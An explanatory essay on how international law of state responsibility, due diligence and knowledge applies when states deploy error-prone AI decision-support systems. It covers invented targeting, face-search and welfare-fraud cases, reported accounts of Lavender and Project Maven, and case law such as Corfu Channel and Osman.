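# Foreseeable machine error and the due diligence duties of states that deploy AI

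## What makes the use of a faulty AI system a legal wrong by a state?

States use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose military targets, identify faces and look for fraud in public benefits. The software makes mistakes, some of which follow patterns its users have already seen. When such a mistake harms someone, one relevant branch of international law is the law of state responsibility, which determines when a state has committed a wrong and what it then owes. The main text is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, observed in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that they in many respects reflect customary law, which binds states because they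 follow it as law.

The mistakes form patterns because developers build most current systems by having software find statistical regularities in large sets of data, rather than by writing out every rule. Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, recounts an experiment in which an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies treated snow in the background as a defining feature. Such a classifier will repeatedly misidentify huskies in snow. A repeatable pattern of mistakes like this, as opposed to a single mistake, is an error tendency.

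Three invented cases show what an error tendency can look like in the hands of a state.

An army fighting an insurgency uses software to recommend targets. The software searches phone records and drone video and marks people who behave like fighters, and an officer approves or rejects each name before a strike. In trials, about one in ten of the people it marked were civilians. Many were taxi drivers, who, like the insurgents' couriers, visit a lot of addresses and talk to a lot of strangers. The officers have read the trial results but keep using the software because it finds targets much faster than they can.

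A city police officer uploads a still from a security camera to face search software, which returns the most similar faces from a database of two million photographs. The manufacturer's tests showed that the software picks out the wrong person far more often when the still shows a dark-skinned woman, and the police force received those figures when it bought the product. Under the force's policy, a match is only a lead, but some detectives make arrests based on one.

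A welfare agency uses software that scores every benefit claim for possible fraud. Claims with the highest scores go to a caseworker, who can suspend payments until the claimant proves that the claim is honest. A pilot study found that the software gives high scores to people whose income changes sharply from month to month. Some fraudsters have incomes like this, but so do fruit pickers and part-time cleaners, and most of the seasonal workers the software flagged in the pilot had done nothing wrong. The agency then put the software into use and told its caseworkers about the problem on a training slide.

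All three are decision-support systems, software that ranks, classifies or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. Their harmful mistakes are false positives, in which the software flags someone who lacks the property it is meant to detect. The army's case is the closest to documented warfare. *A debate moves from fiction to reality* (2025), an article from the UN information center UNRIC, reports that AI tools have already generated strike recommendations in armed conflict.

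### The two elements of a wrongful act

Article 1 of the Commission's text provides that every internationally wrongful act of a state entails its international responsibility. Article 2 contains the test. A state commits such an act when conduct, consisting of an action or an omission,

- is attributable to the state under international law, and
- constitutes a breach of an international obligation of that state.

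Attribution is the legal step that treats the conduct of a person or body as the conduct of a state. It is necessary because a state can act only through people. Attribution is usually straightforward for soldiers and police officers acting on duty, but software complicates it because a machine's output is not obviously anyone's conduct.

A state can be responsible for what it fails to do as much as for what it does. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, as the International Law Commission recounts, the judges held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn other states. They did not need proof that Albania had laid the mines. By the same logic, a complaint about the face search could concern an omission by the police, such as their failure to restrict the searches that the manufacturer's figures showed to be unreliable.

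Article 2 also treats the state as a single legal person. Many domestic systems give ministries and agencies their own legal identity, so a claimant must identify the right one to sue. These divisions do not matter under international law. If an interior ministry chose the face search and a city police force runs it, both act as the same state, which cannot avoid responsibility by having one blame the other.

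Article 2 contains no general requirement that anyone intended harm or that another state suffered damage. Some obligations do include such a requirement; genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group. Where an obligation does not mention intention, the International Law Commission explains, only the act of the state matters. The army therefore cannot answer a complaint about faulty software simply by showing that nobody wanted to kill taxi drivers. A complainant who shows that the officers had read the trial results must still identify an obligation breached by the strike or by the decision to rely on the software.

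### Primary and secondary rules

The 2001 articles do not set out that obligation, because they deal only with what international lawyers call secondary rules. Primary rules, such as the ban on attacking civilians, lay down what a state must or must not do. Secondary rules govern what follows when a state breaks a primary rule. They cover attribution, when a breach occurs, what excuses it, the duty to stop and make reparation, and how other states may respond. Including the primary rules would have meant restating most of international law.

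Suppose the target recommender marks a taxi driver as a target, an officer approves the name, and the driver dies in the strike. The articles determine whether the officer's decision counts as the state's, whether an excuse is available and what the state would owe. Whether the strike was unlawful depends on the law of armed conflict, in particular on what it required the officer and the people who approved the software to do about the risk of a mistake.

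No general rule determines whether deploying a faulty machine is wrongful or lawful. The International Law Commission said that standards such as fault, negligence and want of due diligence vary with context, for reasons connected with the purpose of each primary rule, and it declined to presume any of them as the default. Using the same face search might break no rule when police are looking for a missing child, but break one when they jail the woman it picked out, even if the error rate is identical.

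The primary rule also determines when a breach occurs. The Commission's commentary explains that a state breaches some obligations as soon as its parliament passes an incompatible law, but breaches others only when officials apply that law, especially if they could have applied it lawfully. The commentary does not mention software, but its reasoning carries over fairly naturally. If a state has a duty to assess the fraud detector before using it, the state breaches that duty by approving the detector without an assessment, even if no claimant has yet lost a payment. If the only relevant duty is to treat each claimant fairly, there is no breach until a caseworker suspends someone's payments.

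Boutin argues that states incur responsibility if they fail to ensure, during development or procurement, that military AI complies with their international obligations. This approach is attractive because the people who choose a system may have more influence over its mistakes than the officer who uses it. The argument still depends on a primary rule that applies at that stage. Some treaties contain one, such as the duty in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions to review new weapons before adopting them, but it would be hard to find an equally specific treaty duty for a welfare agency's scoring software.

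### Obligations of result and obligations of conduct

How much a known flaw matters depends on whether the primary rule imposes an obligation of result or an obligation of conduct. A state breaches an obligation of result if it fails to bring about the required outcome, whatever care it took. An obligation of conduct requires effort towards an objective. The International Court of Justice said in its climate opinion that a state breaches such an obligation if it fails to use all means at its disposal to reach the objective, but not if it uses them all and still falls short.

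The European Court of Human Rights has decided a case of each kind. In *Colozza v. Italy* (1985), an Italian court had tried a man in his absence without actually notifying him, sentenced him to six years in prison and given him no later chance to contest the conviction. The European Court treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result. Italy could choose its means, but the man had to end up with an effective opportunity to defend himself. In *Plattform "Ärzte für das Leben" v. Austria* (1988), the Court held that states must take reasonable and appropriate measures to let a lawful demonstration proceed peacefully but cannot guarantee that it will.

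Under an obligation of result, trial data on a faulty system matter little. A state is in breach if the forbidden outcome occurs even once, whether or not it knew of the flaw, unless it has an excuse. Under an obligation of conduct, the same data are central because they bear on what a careful state would have done. Due diligence is the usual measure of the effort required. Its content is unsettled enough that the International Law Commission has taken it up as a new topic, with Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur, as she told the Council of Europe's legal advisers in *Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025).

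The distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result is not always clear. In *Colozza*, the judges compared the required result with what had happened, but they also examined what more Italy could have done, and the International Law Commission concluded that the obligation's label had not determined the outcome. The International Court of Justice likewise said that the line is not necessarily strict and that neither kind of obligation is automatically more onerous. It classed duties to adopt policies as obligations of result, but said that the policy must be capable of achieving the goal, so a state cannot satisfy such a duty by adopting one as a formality. The court was discussing greenhouse gases, but if a judge applied the same reasoning to a welfare agency that responded to a known flaw with only a training slide, that response might be found inadequate.

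### Where the duties come from

Four bodies of law supply most of the relevant primary rules. On the military side, states have repeatedly affirmed that existing law covers the new technology. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons. The target recommender is not an autonomous weapon, since an officer approves each name, but an earlier resolution is broader. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, reports that in December 2024 the Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. A follow-up resolution passed a year later by 167 votes to 5, and the United Nations lists the United States, Russia and Israel among those against. That resolution also set up talks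 in Geneva, so states that voted against it did not necessarily deny that existing law applies. None of these resolutions settles how much error the law tolerates.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war fight. It forbids attacks directed at civilians and attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. It also requires attackers to take feasible precautions, meaning the steps practicable in the circumstances to spare civilians. Most of the dispute about the target recommender falls under this body of law.

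The law on the resort to force governs whether a state may use force against another state. The UN Charter prohibits such force except in self-defense against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorizes it. If the army connected similar software to its coastal missiles, and an officer sank a neighbor's ship because the software had classed a routine passage as an attack, this law would be the first to consult. It applies separately from the law of armed conflict, so a strike can hit a proper military target and still be an unlawful use of force.

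Human rights law protects people against the state in peacetime and, for the most part, in war. The face search and the fraud detector put at risk the rights to life, liberty, privacy, a fair hearing and equal treatment. The International Court of Justice has repeatedly held that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties, also applies when a state exercises its jurisdiction abroad.

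Domestic public law consists of a country's own constitution, administrative law, equality law and data protection law. It is likely to be the most useful of the four for the seasonal worker who has lost a month's benefits, because a national court can cancel the decision or order the agency to stop using the software. Whether the state has breached international law is a separate question. Under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's text, a state cannot defend an international breach by showing that its own law allowed or even required the conduct. Similarly, a national court's finding that the fraud detector is unlawful may be useful evidence in an international case, but it does not by itself establish an international wrong.

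### The state's wrong, the individual's crime and the claim for damages

A wrong by the state is separate from a crime by one of its officials. For most war crimes, the prosecutor must prove something about the accused's state of mind. State responsibility generally requires no such proof, and Boutin stresses that it operates alongside individual criminal responsibility. The officer who approved the taxi driver's name in good faith may have committed no crime, but the state may still have broken its duty to take precautions. A finding that the state is responsible is also not a conviction, because international law does not divide state responsibility into civil and criminal branches as domestic systems do.

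The separation matters most where harm comes from a pattern that no single person created. In *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) examined the US military's own assessments of civilian casualties in its counterterrorism campaign. They found repeated errors, which they describe as the predictable result of a system that did too little to learn from its mistakes, and they argue that the law makes states as well as individuals responsible for preventing some of them. Their evidence concerns a military organization, not AI in particular, but software that tends to err presents the same difficulty because its errors can be spread across many officers who each see only a few names.

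A state that has committed a wrong must make reparation, stop the conduct if it is continuing and, if circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again. With the target recommender, the last two duties could mean withdrawing the software or changing how officers use it, which a payment to one family would not achieve.

Civil liability, by contrast, is the duty to pay damages under domestic law, and it can fall on a public body, an official or a private company. The woman the police arrested after a false match might sue the force for wrongful arrest and the manufacturer over a defective product. The outcome of either claim need not settle whether the state had breached international law. Payment alone is weak evidence of a breach, because states sometimes compensate people for harm that the law permitted. The International Law Commission left such payments outside its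 articles, except that a state commits a wrong if it fails to pay compensation it owes under a primary rule.

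## What does a known error rate tell a state, and is it enough to err less often than people?

In the invented army's trials, about one in ten of the people the software flagged were civilians. This figure is the number of false positives divided by the number of people flagged. A supplier may instead quote the false positive rate, which is the number of false positives divided by the number of civilians the software examined. The two figures can be very different for the same product.

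Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1 percent are true targets. The software detects 90 percent of the true targets and has a false positive rate of 1 percent.

| | True targets | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The software correctly clears 99 percent of the people it should clear, yet 52 percent of its flags are wrong, because true targets are so rare that 1 percent of everyone else outnumbers 90 percent of the targets. If 10 percent of the population were true targets, the same software would produce 90,000 right flags and 9,000 wrong ones, so 9 percent of its flags would be wrong. A buyer who knows the false positive rate therefore also needs to estimate the detection rate, and how common true targets are among the people it plans to search,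 to work out what share of the flags will be wrong.

Small error rates also add up over many decisions. If each decision has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and the decisions are independent, the chance that 100 decisions are all correct is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 percent. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 87 percent, and the expected number of errors is two.

Errors are independent when one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, and software errors often aren't. If the target recommender marks one taxi driver because of whom he phones, it will probably mark other taxi drivers for the same reason. In the extreme case, a single fault spoils either all 100 decisions or none of them. The chance of at least one error then falls to 2 percent, but when the fault occurs it causes 100 mistakes at once, and a short trial could easily miss it. Soldiers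 can share mistakes too, for example after a bad briefing, but software makes this more likely because one copy can give recommendations to every officer in the army.

### Why a rate measured in a test may not last

An error rate applies to a system used in a particular place and time, on particular people. Project Maven, a US military program that uses software to find objects in drone video and other surveillance data, shows how much the place can matter. Its developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), citing figures from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the first models' detection accuracy fell below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent.

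Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, gives a hypothetical example of a similar weakness, in which a system may start to treat all school buses as military objectives after fighters misuse one. Viveros Álvarez also warns that advertised success rates can be misleading because some systems keep learning from changing data after they are tested, which changes their success rates.

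An unchanged system can still become less accurate as its data age. A phone number that belonged to a fighter in September may belong to his cousin in November. The welfare agency faces a similar problem with seasons, since a pilot study run in January would include few people who had just stopped picking fruit.

Users can also change the error rate. Many systems give each person a score and flag everyone above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true targets but usually flags more of the wrong people. Conversely, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) points out that a stricter standard of accuracy means missing more actual targets. A test result is therefore a poor guide to the software's error rate in use unless users keep the threshold used in the test.

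### What the reports on Lavender establish

The best-known error rate in this field comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call that relies on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described software called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

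According to these officers, about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They found Lavender 90 percent accurate, and the army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check could reveal that a woman was using a fighter's phone, but not that his brother was.

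Israel disputes much of this. The IDF, Israel's armed forces, told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. The IDF gave no error rate in its reply that would confirm or correct the 10 percent figure.

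The accounts of the human checks may not fully contradict each other, because the IDF described its directives and the officers reported what they did. The denial that any such predictive system exists is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of a military data science center described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in May 2021. The lecture does not establish how officers used Lavender two years after that. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on an international law blog, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

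Human Rights Watch (2024) said it had not been possible to document when and where the Israeli military used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Wolf uses Lavender to illustrate the law without implying that the army used it as reported, and the discussion below does the same.

The 10 percent figure, if correct, is the share of flags that were wrong, which means about 3,700 of the 37,000 people flagged were misidentified. The false positive rate would be much lower. Lavender reportedly analyzed most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and 3,700 wrong flags among some two million non-militants is less than 0.2 percent. An official could therefore truthfully say that the system correctly cleared more than 99.8 percent of non-militants, even though one in ten of the people it flagged was misidentified.

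The figure of 3,700 is uncertain, partly because of sampling. If the staff checked 400 names, sampling error would put the true share between about 7 and 13 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. A bigger problem is that the threshold changed. One senior officer told +972 Magazine that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that broader definitions of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defense workers. A sample taken before either change cannot give the error rate after it.

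It is also unclear what the staff counted as an error. +972 Magazine describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere says the remaining 10 percent did not belong to its military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration. If the staff accepted any affiliation, they could have counted a ministry clerk as a correct result, and the share of people who were not fighters would be higher than 10 percent. One source said the training data included civil defense workers, which would make the software more likely to mark people who communicate as they do.

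Finally, the sample tested only whether the software had put people in the right category. Wolf separates this step from the later step of identifying and locating the person, which can introduce a new mistake. If an army classified people correctly 90 percent of the time and then found the right person 95 percent of the time, and the two kinds of error were independent, about 14.5 percent of its strikes would miss their proper target. The 10 percent also leaves out relatives and neighbors who die when a bomb hits the right man's house. The 3,700 figure is not a death toll, since the army did not necessarily strike everyone Lavender marked.

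### Does knowing that someone will be wronged mean knowing who?

An army that approved 37,000 names at this error rate would be practically certain that some were wrong, but would not know which. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons distinguishes knowing that an activity will very probably harm somebody (statistical knowledge) from knowing that an act will harm a particular victim (individualized knowledge). A company that starts a large construction project may be confident that some of its workers will be injured, but the law does not ordinarily treat going ahead as even negligent. The law is much harsher on someone who goes ahead knowing that a particular worker will die. Simons defends this difference, with qualifications.

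One argument in its favor is that harm can become nearly certain through scale alone. If a hundred small builders and one very large one are equally careful, each worker faces the same risk, but only the large builder can be nearly certain that somebody will get hurt. It would be strange to call that builder a knowing killer merely because it employs more people. Likewise, the 87 percent chance of at least one error in 100 decisions comes entirely from repetition, and no single person faces more than a 2 percent risk.

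The argument is a much weaker defence for the army than for the builder. By the officers' account of Lavender, an officer who relied on it to approve even a single strike accepted a one-in-ten chance that the man did not belong on the list. That risk is serious even before it is added up across many strikes. Construction workers also usually know about the danger and receive wages for accepting it, whereas the taxi driver has not agreed to any risk.

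The builder also cannot find out in advance which worker will fall, whereas the army can often find out which person on its list drives a taxi by having someone look at where he goes all day. If it decides not to spend that time, it has partly chosen not to know who the victim will be. This matters most for the commander who approves the system, because the commander decides about thousands of names at once and can order more checks for all of them, while the officer at the screen sees one doubtful name.

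A state can be nearly certain that someone will be wronged without knowing who. A prosecutor who had to prove that an officer knew a particular victim was a civilian could not do so with the 10 percent error rate alone. But a duty to take care concerns risks, and a state can act on a risk without knowing who the victim will be. It can restrict the types of search that go wrong most often, or pay for a second review.

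A related puzzle is whether statistics can properly support a legal finding against an individual, a long debate that Ross surveys in *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*. In a standard example, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner stayed out of it. Each prisoner is 99 percent likely to be guilty, but many people think it would be wrong to convict one of them on that figure alone, because the same figure applies to the innocent prisoner. The analogy is limited in war, since armies do not hold criminal trials before they attack, but it fits the welfare agency better. A caseworker who suspends a fruit picker's benefits because most people with such scores are fraudsters has learned nothing about what this fruit picker did.

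### The argument that a machine may be used if it errs less than people

People make mistakes too, and states that defend imperfect software can point to this. One of the officers in the Lavender investigation said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious point, because grief and exhaustion do lead to bad decisions. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

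1. Somebody must carry out the task, and the choice is between people and a machine.
2. The law allows people to carry it out even though they sometimes make mistakes.
3. The machine makes mistakes less often than people do.
4. If the law allows one method, it also allows another that makes mistakes less often.
5. The state may therefore use the machine.

The third premise requires a fair comparison. Both methods must be tested on the same cases, under the same conditions, with the same definition of a mistake. A mistake that keeps someone at a police station for an hour cannot count the same as one that kills a family. The comparison should also be between people working alone and people working with the software, since the software only recommends. Because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, an officer may catch fewer of its mistakes than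 the designers expected. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, likewise concludes that machine learning could make targeting more accurate, but that the benefit depends on how the military uses the model.

Lavender would fail this comparison because there is no human error rate to compare it with. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The older, slower procedure covered a few dozen senior figures. Officers had never attempted a list of 37,000 junior names, so nobody measured how often they would have been wrong.

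This also undermines the first premise. The realistic alternative to the software was probably a much shorter list, and many of the people wrongly marked would not have been on it. A lower error rate can therefore come with more errors. If officers review 200 names and are wrong on 5 percent of them, they make 10 mistakes. If software lets them process 2,000 names with a 2 percent error rate, they make 40. At these rates, the software produces fewer mistakes only if the army uses it for fewer than 500 names.

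However, scale alone does not rule out using the machine. The army in this example would also find 1,960 real fighters instead of 190, and international law does not forbid it to fight more effectively. But the state still has to justify the 30 additional mistakes, which a comparison of error rates leaves out. Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If 1 percent of 13,500 strikes rested on a mistaken identification, that would be 135 strikes. Viveros Álvarez likewise argues that even a low margin of error would put thousands of civilians at risk when software proposes targets at an unprecedented rate.

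Software may also misjudge different people than officers would. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 names belong to taxi drivers, and that 30 of the software's 40 mistakes concern them. Its error rate is then 15 percent for taxi drivers and about 0.6 percent for everyone else. Officers with a 5 percent error rate for every group would have misjudged only 10 of the 200 drivers, so the software is three times worse for taxi drivers even though it errs less often overall. Face search software that errs more often for dark-skinned women raises the same problem.

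The fourth premise has a more basic flaw. Where the law excuses an honest mistake by a soldier or caseworker, it generally does so only if they first took the required care. It does not allow them a set number of mistakes that a machine could make instead. An army that knows its software confuses taxi drivers with couriers, and could easily tell them apart, has not taken that care, even if tired officers would have done worse. The better comparison is with the best method the army could practicably use, which may be the same software with a restriction on it.

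Comparing machines with people is still useful, and can even count against a state that refuses to use a machine. If software reliably reduced mistakes at little cost, an army that had it but relied on guesswork would need to justify that choice. Wolf's analysis supports this because it treats the choice between human and partly automated classification as one of the points at which attackers must take feasible precautions. The same reasoning counts against using software for tasks that people do better.

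An accurate tool can check people's decisions instead of replacing them. Suppose officers choose 200 names, of which 10 are wrong, and software used as a second check catches 8 of the 10. Two mistakes remain, and the software also wrongly rejects some real fighters. A duty to use better tools is most convincing for a use like this, which reduces mistakes without lengthening the list. It is a weaker reason to buy software whose main benefit is finding ten times as many targets.

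### What happened in Somalia after Maven arrived

There is little public evidence on whether targeting software spares civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study published on November 18 by the casualty monitor Airwars with The Intercept, compares alleged US strikes in Somalia during the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those during the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures.

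| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At minimum, about 0.39 civilians died per strike before Maven and 0.52 after it. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for some 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but chance alone could produce a difference of that size, because there were only about nine such strikes in the first period and just over thirty in the second.

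The study cannot show that Maven caused any of this. The US military keeps secret which strikes used the software, so the study compares two periods rather than strikes with and without AI. Either of two other changes at about the same time could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without any software. Shortly before Maven's arrival, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Semafor reports that in 2017 the Pentagon also let lower-level commanders authorize strikes.

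Civilian deaths are also difficult to count. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page covering the campaign since 2007, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions. The study's minimum totals add up to 104 in just four years, presumably because it also includes strikes with a weaker link to the United States. Shabibi therefore concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is a fair challenge to people who advertise Maven as protecting civilians, but any reduction would have been hard to detect with a study of this design.

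Shabibi also describes a 2019 case in Syria that shows how a machine can outperform people at one task without making the final decision safer. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but detection accuracy does not measure whether the people inside are fighters. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

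The Intercept's article contains no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir, which supplies the current Maven system, responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published response includes no casualty figures. Official figures for Somalia would in any case be a poor basis for comparing people with machines. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child who died near El Buur in April 2018. The Intercept (2019) found that the command had initially announced the deaths of five "terrorists" and no civilians, and corrected itself a year later. Until then, the El Buur strike would have counted as a success in any error rate calculated from the command's own records.

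## When does a state count as knowing about an error?

The officers in the invented army have read the trial results, so the army has actual knowledge that its software mistakes taxi drivers for couriers. If the results had stayed in a procurement office, or if nobody had run a trial, the army might still have constructive knowledge, which the law imputes to an actor who should have found something out. Without this concept, a state could escape many duties of care by deliberately staying ignorant.

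### Three cases about what a state knew

The Corfu Channel case concerned Albania's failure to warn ships of a minefield in its waters. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines there, in a channel that the British navy had earlier swept. The International Court of Justice (1949) held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself show that it "necessarily knew, or ought to have known" about the mines, or shift the burden of proof. But because a state's control of its territory also keeps evidence out of its victims' reach, the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

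There was good evidence that Albania knew about the mines. It watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers there that May. When Britain cleared the minefield in November, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not about the mines. The Court's experts then tested whether lookouts could have missed the minelayers. On a moonless night, observers at an Albanian lookout post clearly saw and heard a blacked-out motor ship, whose engine was audible 1,800 meters away. The minelayers would have had to work close to the shore for at least two hours. The Court concluded that they could not have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, a finding of actual knowledge based on indirect evidence. Albania also had time to warn the British ships, because its lookouts had reported them almost two hours before the first explosion.

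Constructive knowledge was central to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). In March 1988, a London teacher obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had missed repeated warnings. Under the Court's test, the family had to show that the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person from a third party's crimes, and that they failed to take steps that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it. Britain wanted to limit responsibility to gross negligence or willful disregard, but the Court found that too rigid.

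The family still lost on this point. The police knew about the teacher's obsession and vandalism at the family's home, but the Court did not think this revealed a danger to life. A psychiatrist had examined the teacher three times and found no mental illness, and the Court thought it unreasonable to expect the police to see more than the psychiatrist had.

The third case concerns the massacre of Muslim men at Srebrenica by Bosnian Serb forces in July 1995. Bosnia sued Serbia, which had long given those forces money and military aid. The International Court of Justice (2007) found no conclusive proof that Serbia's leaders knew of the decision to kill, so it did not hold Serbia complicit in genocide, but it did hold that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. For this breach, it was enough that Serbia "was aware, or should normally have been aware" of the serious danger of genocide.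 Serbia's leaders knew of the deep hatred in the region, and a European Union negotiator had raised his concerns with President Slobodan Milošević while the killings were under way.

### From harm by others to harm by the state's own tools

In all three cases someone other than the state did the harm, so none of them applies automatically to a state's own software. The 2007 judgment expressly confined its test to the Genocide Convention. The knowledge requirement in such cases also stops states from having to answer for everything that other people do. The judges in *Osman* mentioned the unpredictability of human conduct, the limits of police resources and the rights of suspects.

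These reasons are much weaker when the state runs the tool. The state chose to create the risk, it can switch the software off, and software has no presumption of innocence. If a state must act on a serious risk that a stranger will kill someone, it is hard to see why it could ignore an equally serious risk from its own target recommender. The cases therefore seem to set a minimum standard. Some rules about a state's own conduct are stricter because they apply regardless of what the state knew.

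The rule on evidence is the part of Corfu that applies best to AI. The taxi driver's family cannot obtain the trial results, much as Britain could not obtain the lookouts' reports. An expert could even run an equivalent of the visibility test by rerunning the software on old cases to see whether ordinary supervision would have caught the errors. But the inference that Albania knew depended on proof that it was watching. If an agency never checks its results, the experiment shows only what the agency could have learned.

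*Osman*'s reference to an identified individual is harder to apply here, because the welfare agency knows that seasonal workers are at risk but not which ones. In *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations*, Stoyanova (2020) explains that this requirement belongs to the duty to protect particular people. States must also protect the public through adequate rules and supervision, and knowledge of a general problem is enough to trigger that duty. In *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), prisoners on leave had killed a passer-by whom nobody could have identified in advance. The European Court therefore examined Italy's system as a whole, and took reassurance from statistics showing that prisoners in semi-custodial schemes committed very few crimes. A high error rate could presumably count against a state in the same way. However, Stoyanova's survey covers only the right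 to life and the ban on ill-treatment, so applying it to suspended benefits would need further argument.

### The exact failure, the kind of failure or just some failure?

Suppose the army replaces its target recommender with a model whose developer cannot explain its mistakes. The new model recommends a midwife as a target. She drives between villages at odd hours and turns off her phone during births.

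The cases suggest that the foresight required lies between predicting the exact failure and predicting only that a complex system will fail somehow. If the law required the army to foresee this exact failure, the army would never be responsible, and states could reduce their legal exposure by buying the least explainable model available. If a general expectation of failure were enough, every state would be on notice about every machine it owns. The police in *Osman* knew that something was wrong but had no reason to expect a killing. Belgrade knew what kind of atrocity was threatening, though not the plan or the scale of the massacre.

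A state can foresee a kind of failure without being able to explain it. Even if a model is too opaque for an army to tell why it makes errors, the army can count how many of the people the model marks turn out to be civilians, and notice that many of those civilians work at night.

The difficulty is deciding how broadly to describe the kind of error. A description can be too broad, like "misidentified civilians", or too narrow, like "misidentified midwives". A workable limit is that the description must be specific enough for a careful official to have known from it what to do differently. An officer who knows that the system confuses night workers with couriers knows to find out where someone works, but one who knows only that it makes mistakes has no reason to check one name rather than another.

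Systems that keep learning in the field are a harder case. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines an autonomous weapon that learns which houses tend to hide snipers while deployed in the Caucasus. It later attacks a similar-looking house in Yemen by mistake and kills ten civilians. To foresee this, an officer would need to know both how the model works and what this particular unit had learned, so Scherer doubts that anyone could say the officer should have known. This argument is persuasive about the criminal liability of commanders, Scherer's subject, but less so about the state, which knows where each unit has served and can retest it before sending it somewhere new.

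### Is unpredictability itself foreseeable?

Some lawyers argue that a state that cannot predict how its AI system will behave is, for that reason, on notice that the system may err. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) argues that if a state deploys an AI system without adequate training and testing, almost all of the effects are reasonably foreseeable. Buchan is writing about the ban on force between states, and judges foreseeability by what a reasonable state in the same position would have expected. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, reaches a similar conclusion about cyber operations, and suggests that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation by an outsider might break the link between the state and the harm.

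One objection is that this makes every failure foreseeable. Buchan cites critics who warn of "infinite liability" and answers that an objective test limits liability. That answer does not seem sufficient, because a reasonable state also knows that all complex software eventually fails.

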